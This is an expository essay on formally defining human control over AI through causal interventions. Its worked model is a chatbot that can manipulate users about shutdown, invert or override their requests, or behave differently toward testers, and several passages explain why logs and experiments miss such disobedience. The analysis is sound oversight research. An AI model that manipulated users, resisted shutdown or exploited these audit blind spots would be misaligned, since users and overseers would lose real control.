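# Defining Human Control by Causal Intervention on Human Decisions

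## Causal models with decisions in them

One causal definition of human control over an AI system is that a person controls an outcome if a different decision by that person would have changed it. If a chatbot shuts down when a user tells it to, but would have shut down whatever the user said, the user did not control the shutdown. The definition applies to a formal model of a situation, which consists of variables, including choices by people and by the AI, and a rule for how each variable depends on the others. The question is what must be true in such a model for the person, and not the AI, to determine the outcome.

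A precise definition of human control matters most to anyone who wants a computer to check a proof that an AI system is safe. A proof checker works only with the variables in the model it receives, so "people stay in control" must be expressed in those variables before anyone can prove or refute it.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The basic tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. As Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set it out, each variable V in the model has a function that computes its value from its direct causes (its parents in the causal graph) and from one random background factor of its own:

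V = f_V(parents of V, ε_V)

The background factors stand for whatever the modeller leaves out. They are independent of one another and follow a probability distribution. No variable may cause itself through a chain of functions.

All the randomness in such a model comes from the background factors. A background setting gives each of these factors a value, and the functions, applied in causal order, then determine every other variable. The probability of an event is the total probability of the background settings in which it happens.

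An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged. The value that another variable W takes in the altered model is its potential response, W_x. It has a single definite value in any one background setting. A milder operation, the soft intervention, replaces the function for X with another function instead of a constant, so that X still responds to its causes but in a new way.

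*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013, the online copy of a 1994 paper) uses smoking to explain how intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers then get lung cancer more often, so learning that a stranger smokes should raise your estimate of their risk. But do(smoking = yes) deletes the function from the gene to smoking. The gene keeps its value in every background setting, so the cancer does too, and taking up smoking adds no risk.

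*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reviews Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Association questions are about what seeing X suggests about Y, and a table of probabilities is enough to answer them. Intervention questions are about what happens to Y when someone sets X, and answering them requires a graph whose arrows stand for causes. Counterfactual questions are about what Y would have been had X been different, given what in fact happened. Answering them requires the functions that determine each variable, because the calculation first updates the probabilities of the background factors on the facts, then applies the intervention, then computes Y in the altered model. "The user could have stopped it" is a counterfactual claim, which is why definitions of control use structural models rather than simpler ones.

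### Influence diagrams

In an ordinary structural causal model, every variable already has its function, so nothing is left for anyone to decide. The influence diagram, a graph from decision analysis that Howard and Matheson described in 1981, does represent choices. Alongside uncertain variables, it has decision nodes and a utility node, which records how much the decision maker values each result. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision maker knows when choosing. A decision node has no probability distribution. Shachter explains in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that the analyst fills it in afterwards by finding the choices that maximise expected value.

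The other arrows in these diagrams represented probabilistic dependence, which is not enough to answer questions about control. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether the bettor says heads or tails, so a diagram that contains only the bet and the win needs no arrow between them. But given the state of the coin, the bet determines whether the bettor wins. If the coin lands heads, saying "heads" wins and saying "tails" loses.

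*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, a longer 1995 paper by the same two researchers, turned this into a definition. A variable is responsive to a decision if, in at least one possible state of the world, two different acts would give the variable different values. The paper adds that a responsive variable is "to some degree" under the decision maker's control. This is very nearly the causal definition of human control, but it was published three decades earlier and does not involve AI.

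They also objected that Pearl's account of interventions is circular. Take a model in which wealth makes people happy, and suppose someone hands a man a large sum of money and tells him it is stolen. This counts as do(wealthy = yes) only if the man does not care where money comes from. Otherwise the act affects his happiness directly as well as through his wealth. Recognizing this requires causal knowledge, so the idea of a clean intervention presupposes the notion of cause it was supposed to explain. The same problem applies to human control. Writing do(H = 0) for "the user asks for shutdown" assumes that only the request changes, but whatever prompts a real request, such as an alarming news story, may change much else.

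Their own remedy was to represent the possible interventions as decision variables and to require that every variable a decision affects be a deterministic function of its parents. All the uncertainty then lies in variables that no decision can affect. Building on work by Howard, they called this canonical form. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a diagram in that form as a decision-theoretic version of the model Pearl uses for counterfactuals, so the two traditions had more or less converged by then.

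The model in use today combines them. Dawid proposed it in 2002 as a "functional influence diagram"; Everitt and colleagues call it a structural causal influence model. Its graph, a causal influence diagram, divides the variables into decisions, utilities and ordinary variables, and the arrows into utilities and ordinary variables represent causes. These variables have functions and background factors, as in Pearl's models. Decisions have no function until a policy supplies one. A policy is a rule that sets each decision based on what the agent observes at that point, which the graph shows as the decision's parents. Everitt and colleagues also let the policy draw on a random factor, so that an agent can randomise.

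Once the AI's policy is specified, every variable has a function, and the model is an ordinary structural causal model in which do(X = x) has its usual meaning. Without a policy, an intervention upstream of the AI's decisions has no definite effect downstream of them. Whether a person controls an outcome therefore depends on both the model and the policy. The same chatbot, in the same situation, can leave its user in control under one policy but not under another.

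Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do when it is trained to maximise some objective.

### A chatbot with an off switch

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use a six-variable model that is small enough to work through by hand. It represents a highly capable future chatbot whose makers have trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some users value the conversation, while others would be better off without it. The chatbot can shape the conversation to influence whether a user asks it to stop. It can also ignore the request and open a new chat window.

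| Variable | Meaning | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Whether the chatbot manipulates the user (1 = yes) | The AI decides |
| L | The user's latent values (1 = values the conversation, 0 = disvalues it) | A fair coin |
| H | The user's request (0 = "shut down", 1 = "carry on") | H = M xor L |
| O | The chatbot's response to the request (0 = stop, 1 = carry on) | The AI decides |
| S | Whether the chatbot is still running (0 = shut down) | S = O |
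| U | The user's utility | U = S(2L − 1) |

The expression M xor L equals 1 when exactly one of M and L is 1. So without manipulation H = L and users ask for what suits them, while with manipulation H = 1 − L and they ask for the opposite. Assuming that manipulation reverses every user's request is crude, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The utility is +1 when the chatbot keeps talking to someone who values it, −1 when it keeps talking to someone who does not, and 0 when it is off.

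Although O stands for "obey", O = 1 does not mean that the chatbot obeys; it obeys when O = H. U is the user's utility, not the chatbot's. The chatbot is worrying because its goal is to maximise conversation time, but none of the six variables represents that goal.

Carey and Everitt keep O and S separate, even though one copies the other here, because the two can differ in their general version of the problem. A system might try to shut down but fail because it had earlier set up other AI agents that carry on its work, or a person might pull the plug and override whatever the system had decided.

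Under the policy that Carey and Everitt call respect-obey, the chatbot does not manipulate (M = 0) and does as the user asks (O = H). Only the coin is random, so there are two background settings.

| L | Probability | M | H = M xor L | O = H | S = O | U = S(2L − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. No policy can beat that, since the best policy is to talk to the users who value it and be off for the rest.

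With the policy in place, Pearl's three levels give three different values for the user's utility when the request is "carry on". Among users who make that request, utility is 1, because without manipulation only users with L = 1 make it. Under do(H = 1), the request is no longer evidence about the user. The coin is still fair and the chatbot runs in both background settings, so utility is +1 in one and −1 in the other, for an average of 0. The counterfactual level concerns a user who asked for shutdown, and what would have happened had the request been "carry on". That user has L = 0, so the chatbot would have kept running and utility would have been −1. It would be a serious error to read the first value off a log of conversations and treat it as the effect of the request.

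A soft intervention that replaces H = M xor L with H = L makes the model describe a user whom the chatbot cannot sway. Carey and Everitt use such interventions to represent people who change. They give U a new function when a user comes to like the chatbot, and H a new function when that user, as a result, stops asking it to shut down.

### Whose decision is H?

H is the human decision node, the variable that stands for a person's choice or instruction, whatever its shape in the diagram. Carey and Everitt draw it as an ordinary variable with a fixed function, and only M and O as decisions, because they study the AI's decision problem, and from the AI's side the user's behaviour is part of the environment. Decision analysts have long done the same. In Shachter's example of a medical screening test, the treatment is a decision when the patient draws the diagram, but an uncertain variable when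 the clinic that offers the test draws it, because the treatment is then somebody else's choice.

A model with several agents treats the two sides alike. Hammond and colleagues start from the multi-agent influence diagrams of Koller and Milch, in which every agent has its own decision nodes and utilities, and add the causal machinery. In such a model, H would be the user's decision and would have no function until the user adopts a policy. If that policy is H = M xor L, the result is the same structural causal model as before, and every intervention on H has the same effects.

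In models of several agents, the function for H usually comes from assuming that each agent responds as well as it can to the others. Under that assumption, a user who knew M and L and faced an obedient chatbot would choose H = L, never H = M xor L, so the model would not contain the manipulation. Carey and Everitt count it as an advantage that their set-up allows any human behaviour, whereas the earlier off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) allowed only rational or approximately rational behaviour. The framework of Hammond and colleagues can also represent a gullible user, since the modeller may specify any rule for how agents pick their policies, but the modeller has to build in the gullibility explicitly.

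Drawing H as a decision also exposes an ambiguity that a single-agent diagram hides, namely whether the AI can change its policy in response to an intervention on the user's behaviour. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agents fix their policies, when they can still adapt, from interventions made afterwards. The causal test of human control uses the second kind, because it varies H while holding the AI's policy fixed. A chatbot whose obedience depends on the user seldom wanting to stop it can therefore pass the test, even if it would switch to a different policy on learning that the user had become more willing to turn it off.

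## The basic test: whether changing the human's decision changes the outcome

Fix the AI's policy π, so that every variable has a function, and pick one background setting ε. The human decision H controls an outcome Y in that setting if H has two possible values, h and h', such that

Y_{H=h}(ε) ≠ Y_{H=h'}(ε)

The test compares the outcomes of two runs of the model, with the same policy and background factors, in which we set the person's decision to different values. For the chatbot, the outcome is S, whether it is still running. The decision H has only two values, so the test compares do(H = 0) with do(H = 1).

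The test can compare any two decisions h and h', whether or not the person actually chose either of them. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) takes the standard definition of counterfactual dependence from Halpern. That definition starts from the actual choice and requires that some other choice would have changed the outcome. The two definitions are equivalent. If Y differs between h and h', its actual value cannot equal both, so switching from the actual choice to at least one of them would have changed the outcome. Conversely, if switching from the actual choice to another changes Y, those two choices can serve as h and h'.

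### Variants of the test

The definition determines whether a person has control in one background setting, which for the chatbot means one user in one conversation. A claim about the whole system has to combine the results across settings and specify how much the person must be able to change. The variants below are constructed for comparison, and their names are not standard terms.

| Variant | Condition |
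|---|---|
| Some-setting | In at least one background setting of positive probability, two choices give different outcomes |
| Every-setting | In each background setting of positive probability, two choices give different outcomes |
| Distributional | For some outcome y and some choices h and h', P(Y = y) under do(H = h) differs from P(Y = y) under do(H = h') |
| Reach | In each background setting, for every outcome y, some choice brings about y |
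| Fixed-choice reach | For every outcome y, one and the same choice brings about y in all background settings |

The some-setting variant is the weakest. A chatbot that obeyed one user in a million would pass it. Heckerman and Shachter call this variant responsiveness, and Everitt and colleagues use the same form in the other direction, to define when an AI's decision responds to a variable in its environment.

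The distributional variant tests only whether changing the decision changes how often each outcome occurs across background settings. If the decision makes no difference in any setting, it cannot change these frequencies, as Heckerman and Shachter prove, so passing the distributional test implies passing the some-setting test. It does not imply passing the every-setting test. Suppose the chatbot tosses a coin when asked to shut down, obeying on heads and ignoring the request on tails. The request raises the probability of shutdown from 0 to 1/2, but it makes no difference in the half of background settings where the coin lands tails.

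Comparing averages is a weaker test still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives one natural proposal for models that involve chance, which defines causal effect as the difference between two expected values. With respect-obey, the user's average utility is 0 under do(H = 1), where gains and losses cancel, and also 0 under do(H = 0), where the chatbot is off. By this definition, the request has no effect on utility, although it changes every user's utility. The off switch benefits users because they ask for what suits them, and an intervention that forces the same request on everybody prevents them from doing so.

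The two reach variants concern what the person can bring about. When the outcome has two values, as S does, any dependence puts both within reach, so reach and the every-setting test coincide. They can differ when the outcome has three values. Suppose the chatbot can be off, running in the old window or running in a new one, and the user's request determines only which window it uses. The outcome depends on the request in every setting, but the user cannot turn the chatbot off. Two possible requests can put at most two outcomes within reach, so a person with a yes-or-no button never has reach over an outcome with more than two values.

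### Seven policies for one chatbot

The table applies the test to seven policies. Respect-obey and manipulate-invert come from Carey and Everitt, and the other five are additions for comparison. The L-reading policy needs an extra arrow from L to O because the chatbot detects the user's values directly. The coin policy needs an extra variable C, a fair coin flip, independent of L, that the chatbot sees before it responds.

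| Policy | M | Rule for O | P(S = 0) under do(H = 0) | P(S = 0) under do(H = 1) | S depends on H in | Expected U without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | 0 | O = H | 1 | 0 | every setting | 1/2 |
| Manipulate-obey | 1 | O = H | 1 | 0 | every setting | −1/2 |
| Manipulate-invert | 1 | O = 1 − H | 0 | 1 | every setting | 1/2 |
| Always shut down | 0 | O = 0 | 1 | 1 | no setting | 0 |
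| Never shut down | 0 | O = 1 | 0 | 0 | no setting | 0 |
| L-reading | 0 | O = L | 1/2 | 1/2 | no setting | 1/2 |
| Coin | 0 | O = H xor C | 1/2 | 1/2 | every setting | 0 |

These numbers reflect four ways the chatbot can respond to a request in a single background setting. It can do what the user asks, do the opposite, stop regardless of the request, or run regardless of the request. These are the only possibilities because there are two requests and two outcomes. Heckerman and Shachter classify patients in the same way, in an example they adapt from Angrist and colleagues. A physician recommends for or against a treatment. Compliers follow the recommendation, defiers do the opposite, and always-takers take the treatment and never-takers refuse it whatever the physician recommends.

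Write p_obey, p_invert, p_stop and p_run for the probabilities of the four kinds of setting. Then:

P(S = 0) under do(H = 0) = p_obey + p_stop

P(S = 0) under do(H = 1) = p_invert + p_stop

The request changes the outcome in both the obeying and the inverting settings, so the probability that the user controls shutdown is p_obey + p_invert. But the difference between the two intervention probabilities is p_obey − p_invert. The setting-by-setting tests add the two kinds of dependence, whereas in the distributional test they can cancel.

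### Dependence in the wrong direction

Manipulate-invert passes the every-setting test, as respect-obey does. The chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what suits them, then does the opposite of what they ask. A user who values the conversation asks for shutdown, and the chatbot keeps talking. A user who does not value it tells the chatbot to carry on, and it stops. No user gets what they asked for, but the policy passes because the opposite request would have changed the outcome in every case.

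In one sense, this is still control. A sailor turns a boat left by pushing the tiller right, and a user who knew that the chatbot inverted requests could steer it by asking for the reverse of what they wanted. But an instruction, unlike a tiller movement, has content. If a user types "shut down" and the conversation continues, the chatbot has not obeyed, even if the reverse instruction would have reliably worked. The basic test doesn't specify which value of H should go with which value of S. A definition meant to guarantee that people get what they ask for has to specify that pairing, as obedience does by requiring S = 0 under do(H = 0).

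Specifying the pairing doesn't enable the test to detect manipulation. Manipulate-obey has the same intervention probabilities as respect-obey, since the chatbot does whatever the user asks in both cases. But users are much worse off under manipulate-obey, because those who would enjoy the conversation end it and those whom it harms prolong it. The test misses this because do(H = h) deletes the function that computes H, and with it the arrow from M to H, so the calculation leaves out whatever the AI does to shape the decision. A separate condition has to cover how the person came to make that decision.

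### What logs can and cannot establish

In the table, the user controls shutdown in every setting under respect-obey and in none under L-reading. But an auditor with a complete record of every conversation, including the user's true values, could not tell the two policies apart. Under either policy, half of the conversations are with users who value the chatbot, and it carries on when they tell it to. The other half are with users who do not value it, and it shuts down when they ask. The policies would behave differently only if a user's request did not match their values, for example if a user who enjoyed the conversation had to stop and go to work. The respect-obey chatbot would then stop and the L-reading chatbot would carry on, but in this model, without manipulation, no user makes such a request.

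Without manipulation, H = L, and substituting that into O = H gives O = L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with the same structure, in which substituting one linear equation into another yields a second system with the same solutions. Both systems imply the same correlations in the data, but intervening on a certain variable changes another in only one of them.

More observational data would not help. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022, shows that observational data leave the effects of interventions undetermined for almost all structural causal models, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for a family of models with n yes-or-no variables, specifying what every intervention would do may take a number of further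 bits proportional to n², even with infinite observational data. This is a worst-case result, and a particular system may need far fewer bits.

Logs are not worthless, however. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, the online copy of a paper from 2000, derive the tightest limits that data can place on what they call the probability of necessity and sufficiency. This is the probability that an outcome would respond to a cause both ways, occurring with it and failing to occur without it. If the cause is a request for shutdown and the outcome is shutdown, it equals p_obey. From logs alone the limits are:

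0 ≤ p_obey ≤ P(H = 0, S = 0) + P(H = 1, S = 1)

The right-hand side is the share of conversations in which the chatbot did what the user asked. For respect-obey and L-reading that share is 1, so p_obey could be anything from 0 to 1. For manipulate-invert it is 0, so p_obey must also be 0, and the chatbot never obeys in the full sense. An auditor can therefore use logs of ignored requests to refute obedience, but can't establish it from logs of granted requests, however many there are. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls the lower limit "vacuous", and an auditor would need an informative lower limit to guarantee obedience.

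A better test is an experiment in which testers choose each request by tossing a coin, ignoring what the user would have wanted. Respect-obey stops after every shutdown request and after no other request. L-reading stops half the time, whichever request the testers send.

Combining the logs with the experiment settles the L-reading case. In the logs, half of all users ask for shutdown, and the chatbot stops for every one of them. When the testers ask for shutdown on everybody's behalf, the chatbot still stops in only half of the conversations. The users who would have asked anyway account for that half, so the chatbot stops for none of the others. The same reasoning about do(H = 1) shows that it still stops for the first group when the testers tell it to carry on. The request therefore makes no difference in any setting. Neither the logs nor the experiment could have shown this alone, which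 is an instance of Tian and Pearl's general finding that the two kinds of data together narrow the limits further than either does by itself.

### The coin

The coin policy has the same intervention probabilities as L-reading, 1/2 and 1/2, so both fail the distributional test. But under the coin policy O = H xor C, so changing H changes O, and therefore S, whichever way the coin has landed. The chatbot obeys the request when C = 0 and inverts it when C = 1, each with probability 1/2, so p_obey and p_invert have a difference of 0 and a sum of 1. The fair-coin bet that Heckerman and Shachter use to separate causal from probabilistic dependence has the same structure, with the bet in place of the request.

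Which verdict is right depends on what the user knows. In every conversation, the other request would have produced the other result. But a user who cannot see the coin cannot tell which request produces which result, and the chance of shutdown is 1/2 whatever they ask for. The policy passes the reach test and fails fixed-choice reach. If the user's screen shows the coin, a user who wants the chatbot off can set H = C, which gives O = C xor C = 0 and shuts it down every time. The model's functions for O and S are the same in both cases, and only the information available to the user has changed. Setting-by-setting dependence therefore captures whether the user's decision affects the outcome, but usable control also requires the user to know which decision leads to which outcome.

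The coin also shows that experiments can fail to reveal whether S depends on H. Under another policy, O = C, the chatbot ignores the request and follows the coin. This policy and the earlier one produce the same logs, with each of the four combinations of H and S in a quarter of the conversations. Experiments also give the same results, since the chatbot stops half the time after either request. But S depends on H in every setting under the earlier policy and in none under O = C. Tian and Pearl's limits for these data are 0 and 1/2, and the two policies sit at opposite ends. Pearl's hierarchy places counterfactuals a step above interventions, and *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that two models can usually match on every intervention and still differ on counterfactuals. An auditor could distinguish the two policies by also recording C, but would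 first have to know that the coin existed.

If we assume that the chatbot never does the opposite of what the user asks, then p_invert = 0, and the difference between the two intervention probabilities is exactly the probability that the user is in control. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists often make the corresponding assumption that exposure to a risk factor never protects anybody. Monotonicity is plausible for a badly built chatbot that sometimes misses a request, but much less safe to assume for one that might work against its users. We also cannot always detect from data that it is false. Tian and Pearl derive inequalities that must hold if monotonicity does, and manipulate-invert violates them, but the coin policy satisfies them all while inverting half of its users' requests.

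All of this assumes that the coin would have landed the same way had the user asked for something else. That is reasonable if the toss comes before the request. If the chatbot tosses the coin afterwards, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. Beckers develops causal models that do without such facts, in which a variable's causes determine only a set of possible values for it. He distinguishes an outcome that would certainly have been different from one that might have been. A definition of control based on "might have been different" would count too much as control. If the modeller draws an arrow from the request to S and lets S take either value after any request, the outcome might have been different even when the chatbot ignores the user.

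### Control as causation

The philosopher James Woodward defends an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would change Y. On this account, causes are things one could in principle use to manipulate their effects. Beckers describes a cause in this sense as a tool that gives "a certain amount of control" over its effect. The basic test of human control takes X to be a person's decision. It corresponds to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a total cause, which counts only the net result of all the routes from X to Y. If a request shortened each conversation but led the chatbot to start proportionally more of them, the two effects on total conversation time would cancel, and the request would not control the total.

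A path of arrows from H to S is necessary for control but not sufficient. Beckers proves that an outcome can depend only on variables upstream of it in the graph, but he also shows that an upstream variable may make no difference. In his example, Z decides whether X equals A or −A, and Y is the absolute value of X, so changing Z never changes Y. We can therefore sometimes show from the graph alone that a person lacks control, by finding no path, but to show that a person has control we also need to know the functions, including the AI's policy.

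Woodward's account also gives a reply to the charge of circularity that Heckerman and Shachter brought against Pearl's interventions. He lays down conditions for a process I to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- I alone determines X, overriding its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the route through X.

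These conditions are causal, so the account cannot reduce causation to something else. But they concern I and its causes, and none of them requires knowing whether X affects Y, so an experiment can still find that out. A fair experiment on the chatbot must also meet these conditions. If the chatbot recognises the testers' requests and treats them differently from real ones, the testing affects S by a route that bypasses the request, and the results do not measure the effect of H.

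The third condition on the list explains what went wrong with the L-reading policy. Carey and Everitt's informal test of control is to ask what would happen if people changed their minds. If a user asks for shutdown because they have come to dislike the conversation, the L-reading chatbot stops, and the user seems to be in control. But L caused the change in the request and also affects S directly, so the change was not an intervention on the request. If only the request changes, as it would for the user who has to go to work, the chatbot keeps talking. A chatbot can follow people's values closely while ignoring their instructions, and only changing the request alone reveals this.

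Philosophers also disagree about whether an intervention has to be possible. For Pearl, replacing a function in the model is enough. Others require that the change be possible in some more demanding sense. This matters when a user has been manipulated so thoroughly that nothing would ever lead them to ask for shutdown. Replacing the function for H with H = 0 still shuts an obedient chatbot down, so under the basic test this user is in control. The user would also be in control under Woodward's requirement, because he counts an intervention as possible whenever a well-grounded theory can determine what would follow from it, even if no physical process could carry it out. A critic who thinks such a user has lost control needs a stricter notion of what people are able to decide, which neither version of interventionism provides.

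Interventionists deliberately made their account of causation independent of human agency, so that the moon can cause the tides. The test likewise applies in the same way whether a human or an AI makes the decision. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses a closely related notion, a "control variable" for an outcome, to discuss when an AI system has causal control over its own actions. A person and an AI can both pass the test. In the chatbot model, S = O, so the chatbot's response controls shutdown in every setting under all seven policies, including respect-obey. Passing the test shows that the user's decision makes a difference to the outcome, but the AI's decisions may make as much difference or more.

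## Backup mechanisms, overrides and several overseers

Suppose that one evening a user tells an obedient chatbot to shut down, and it does. If it had still been running at midnight, a timer would have turned it off. The chatbot would have been off the next morning whatever the user had asked for, so by the basic test the user did not control whether it would be off then. But the user did turn it off, and the timer had no effect.

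In a variant without the timer, the chatbot has already decided to end the conversation, perhaps to free computing power for another user. It would accept a request to stop but override a request to continue. The user happens to ask it to stop. Again, the outcome does not depend on the request. Many people would still say that the user with the timer was in control and that this user only seemed to be, because the chatbot would follow the request only if it agreed with it.

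The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced cases like the override in 1969 to argue that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes a version in which Jones fatally poisons Smith. Had Jones not done so, a hidden observer named Black would have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith instead. Beckers considers Jones clearly responsible for the death, even though Jones could not have prevented it.

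### The same equations for the timer and the override

Three variables are enough to describe either case. H is the user's request, as before (0 for "shut down"), and S is now whether the chatbot is running the next morning. B is the backup, which equals 1 if the timer goes off or, in the other case, if the chatbot overrides the user. The backup acts only when the user asks the chatbot to carry on, and the chatbot keeps running only if the user asks for that and the backup does not act:

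B = H

S = H(1 − B)

If H = 0, then B = 0 and S = 0. If H = 1, then B = 1 and S = 1 × 0 = 0. Beckers's equations for Jones and Black have the same form.

This pattern is called preemption. Either of two routes could have produced the outcome, but one operates and prevents the other from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses Alice a loan because of her gender, and so never runs the credit check that would also have led to a refusal.

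The two equations are the same whether B stands for a timer or for the AI's own policy, so a definition of control that uses only these equations must give the same result in both cases. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism, and it affects every definition of causation that relies on structural equations alone.

### Committees and joint interventions

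An outcome may also not depend on any single person even when nobody has a backup. Suppose three overseers decide by majority vote whether to shut the chatbot down, and all three vote for shutdown. If any one of them had voted differently, shutdown would still have won by two votes to one. So none of the three controls the outcome, although the committee as a whole does.

The remedy is to set several decisions at once with a joint intervention, do(H₁ = h₁, …, Hₖ = hₖ). A set of human decisions jointly controls an outcome Y in a background setting if two joint interventions on the set lead to different values of Y. In the committee, S = 1 exactly when at least two votes equal 1. When all votes are 0, changing one leaves S at 0 but changing any two makes S = 1, so each pair of overseers has joint control of S.

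Adding people to a set that has joint control never removes that control, because the test can set the added people's decisions to what they would have been anyway. This makes "humanity as a whole controls the outcome" a very weak claim. The smallest sets with joint control are more informative, since they show how many people would have to change their decisions together to change the outcome. The test does not measure whether those people could coordinate, so two overseers can have joint control even if they have never met.

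Control also depends on whether the overseers vote independently. If they do, one vote makes a difference exactly when the other two disagree. In a two-to-one vote, either member of the majority could reverse the outcome alone, so each has control and the dissenter does not. But if two members always copy the chair, setting the chair's vote with do(H₁ = 1) changes all three votes, so the chair controls the outcome even though the vote is unanimous.

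### Actual causation

Claims about particular events, such as "the faulty brakes caused this accident", concern what philosophers call actual causation, unlike general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Courts often test for actual causation by asking whether the accident would have happened but for the brakes. This "but-for" test checks for counterfactual dependence, and it fails for both the timer and the committee.

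Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a more permissive definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. Let X be one variable or several. In a given model and background setting, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
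2. There are other values x' for X, and a set W of other variables, such that changing X to x' while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. If W contains the backup, holding W at its actual value stops the backup from responding to the change in X. Halpern motivates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so otherwise. People explain why Suzy broke the bottle by pointing out that Billy's rock did not hit it, so the definition holds that fact fixed. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) justifies holding such facts fixed as a way to keep the imagined situation close to the actual one.

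In the timer case, H = 0 and S = 0 both occur, so the first condition holds. For the second, we take W = {B} and hold B at 0, because the timer did not go off. Changing H to 1 then gives S = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the chatbot keeps running and the second condition holds. X is a single variable, so the third condition also holds, and the user's request therefore caused the shutdown.

The calculation for the override is identical, so that user's request also caused the shutdown. A chatbot that always shuts down without reading the request produces the same results for S, but it has no backup to hold fixed, so the request is not a cause. Actual causation therefore distinguishes a chatbot that ignores people from one that grants their requests but is ready to override them, though it does not distinguish the override from the timer.

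In the committee, no single vote is an actual cause, because the other votes, held at their actual value of 0, still form a majority for shutdown. Two votes together are a cause, since changing both keeps the chatbot running and changing either alone does not. All three together are not a cause, because changing two is enough. Halpern calls each element of such a combination "part of a cause", and suggests that people often mean such a part when they speak of a cause in ordinary speech. The committee is an example of overdetermination, in which more factors favour the outcome than are needed to produce it.

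The 2001 and 2005 versions count each vote as a cause by itself, because they also allow us to set another overseer's vote to a value it did not have. This can give odd results. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, those versions count only the 17 votes as causes of the victory. But if the ballot also includes a third candidate, who receives no votes, the 2 votes for the loser count as causes too. The 2015 version avoids this. It is also easier to compute, which matters for automated checking. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed set W works for a single event, although finding one may still take very long.

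Beckers discusses Rosenberg and Glymour's objection to the 2015 definition. They imagine a gang leader who orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder. The leader and the gang all shoot at once, and any one of the shots would have killed the victim. Under the 2015 definition, only the leader is a cause of the death, because it depends on his decision alone. Likewise, if a manager at an AI company pressed one of several off switches and an engineer pressed another on the manager's orders, the engineer would not count as a cause of the shutdown.

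Beckers prefers a definition based on whether an event is a necessary member of a set of events that together suffice for the outcome, plus a comparison with what the alternative would have caused. This definition counts the followers too. But in the Frankfurt case it implies, as Halpern's does, that Jones caused the death. In his later work on nondeterministic models, Beckers starts instead by asking whether the outcome would depend on the event if we ignored the backup process. This doesn't distinguish the timer from the override either, because ignoring the backup restores dependence in both cases.

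### Why causing an outcome is not enough for safety

An override is more worrying when the chatbot accepts "carry on" but would override "shut down". If the user says "carry on", exchanging the roles of 0 and 1 in the earlier calculation shows that the user's request caused the chatbot to keep running. This conversation would satisfy a safety condition that required only that the human decision be an actual cause of what happened, but it fails the dependence test because the user could not have stopped the chatbot.

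A stricter alternative requires the human decision to be a cause in every background setting. If a user says "shut down" and the chatbot overrides the request, the override causes the chatbot to keep running and the request does not, so the policy fails as soon as any user asks for shutdown. But a chatbot that could steer all its users into saying "carry on" would pass, because it would never receive a shutdown request. The dependence test still rejects that chatbot because the test sets H to "shut down" by intervention. The timer also fails the stricter requirement, because when a user asks the chatbot to carry on past midnight and the timer stops it, the timer is the cause.

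Actual causation was developed to answer a different question, which is who or what brought about something that has already happened. Beckers uses it in a definition of moral responsibility that also includes conditions on the agent's control and beliefs. The control condition applies to the agent's action, not its outcome. Jones had no control over whether Smith died, but he controlled whether he poisoned Smith, so he is responsible for the death if he also meets the other two conditions. The user with the timer may seem to be in control partly because we credit that user with the shutdown, which we can do even if the user could not have prevented it.

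### What is normal, and who owns the backup

If two cases have the same equations, any difference between them must come from outside the equations. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proposed adding information about what normally happens, and Halpern and Hitchcock developed the proposal further. Their motivating example involves two bodyguards who want to look like heroes. One puts an antidote in their client's drink, and the other adds poison only once the antidote is in. The client survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, since without it there would have been no poison. But the equations match those for an assassin with a backup, where most people agree that the assassin who administered the poison caused the death.

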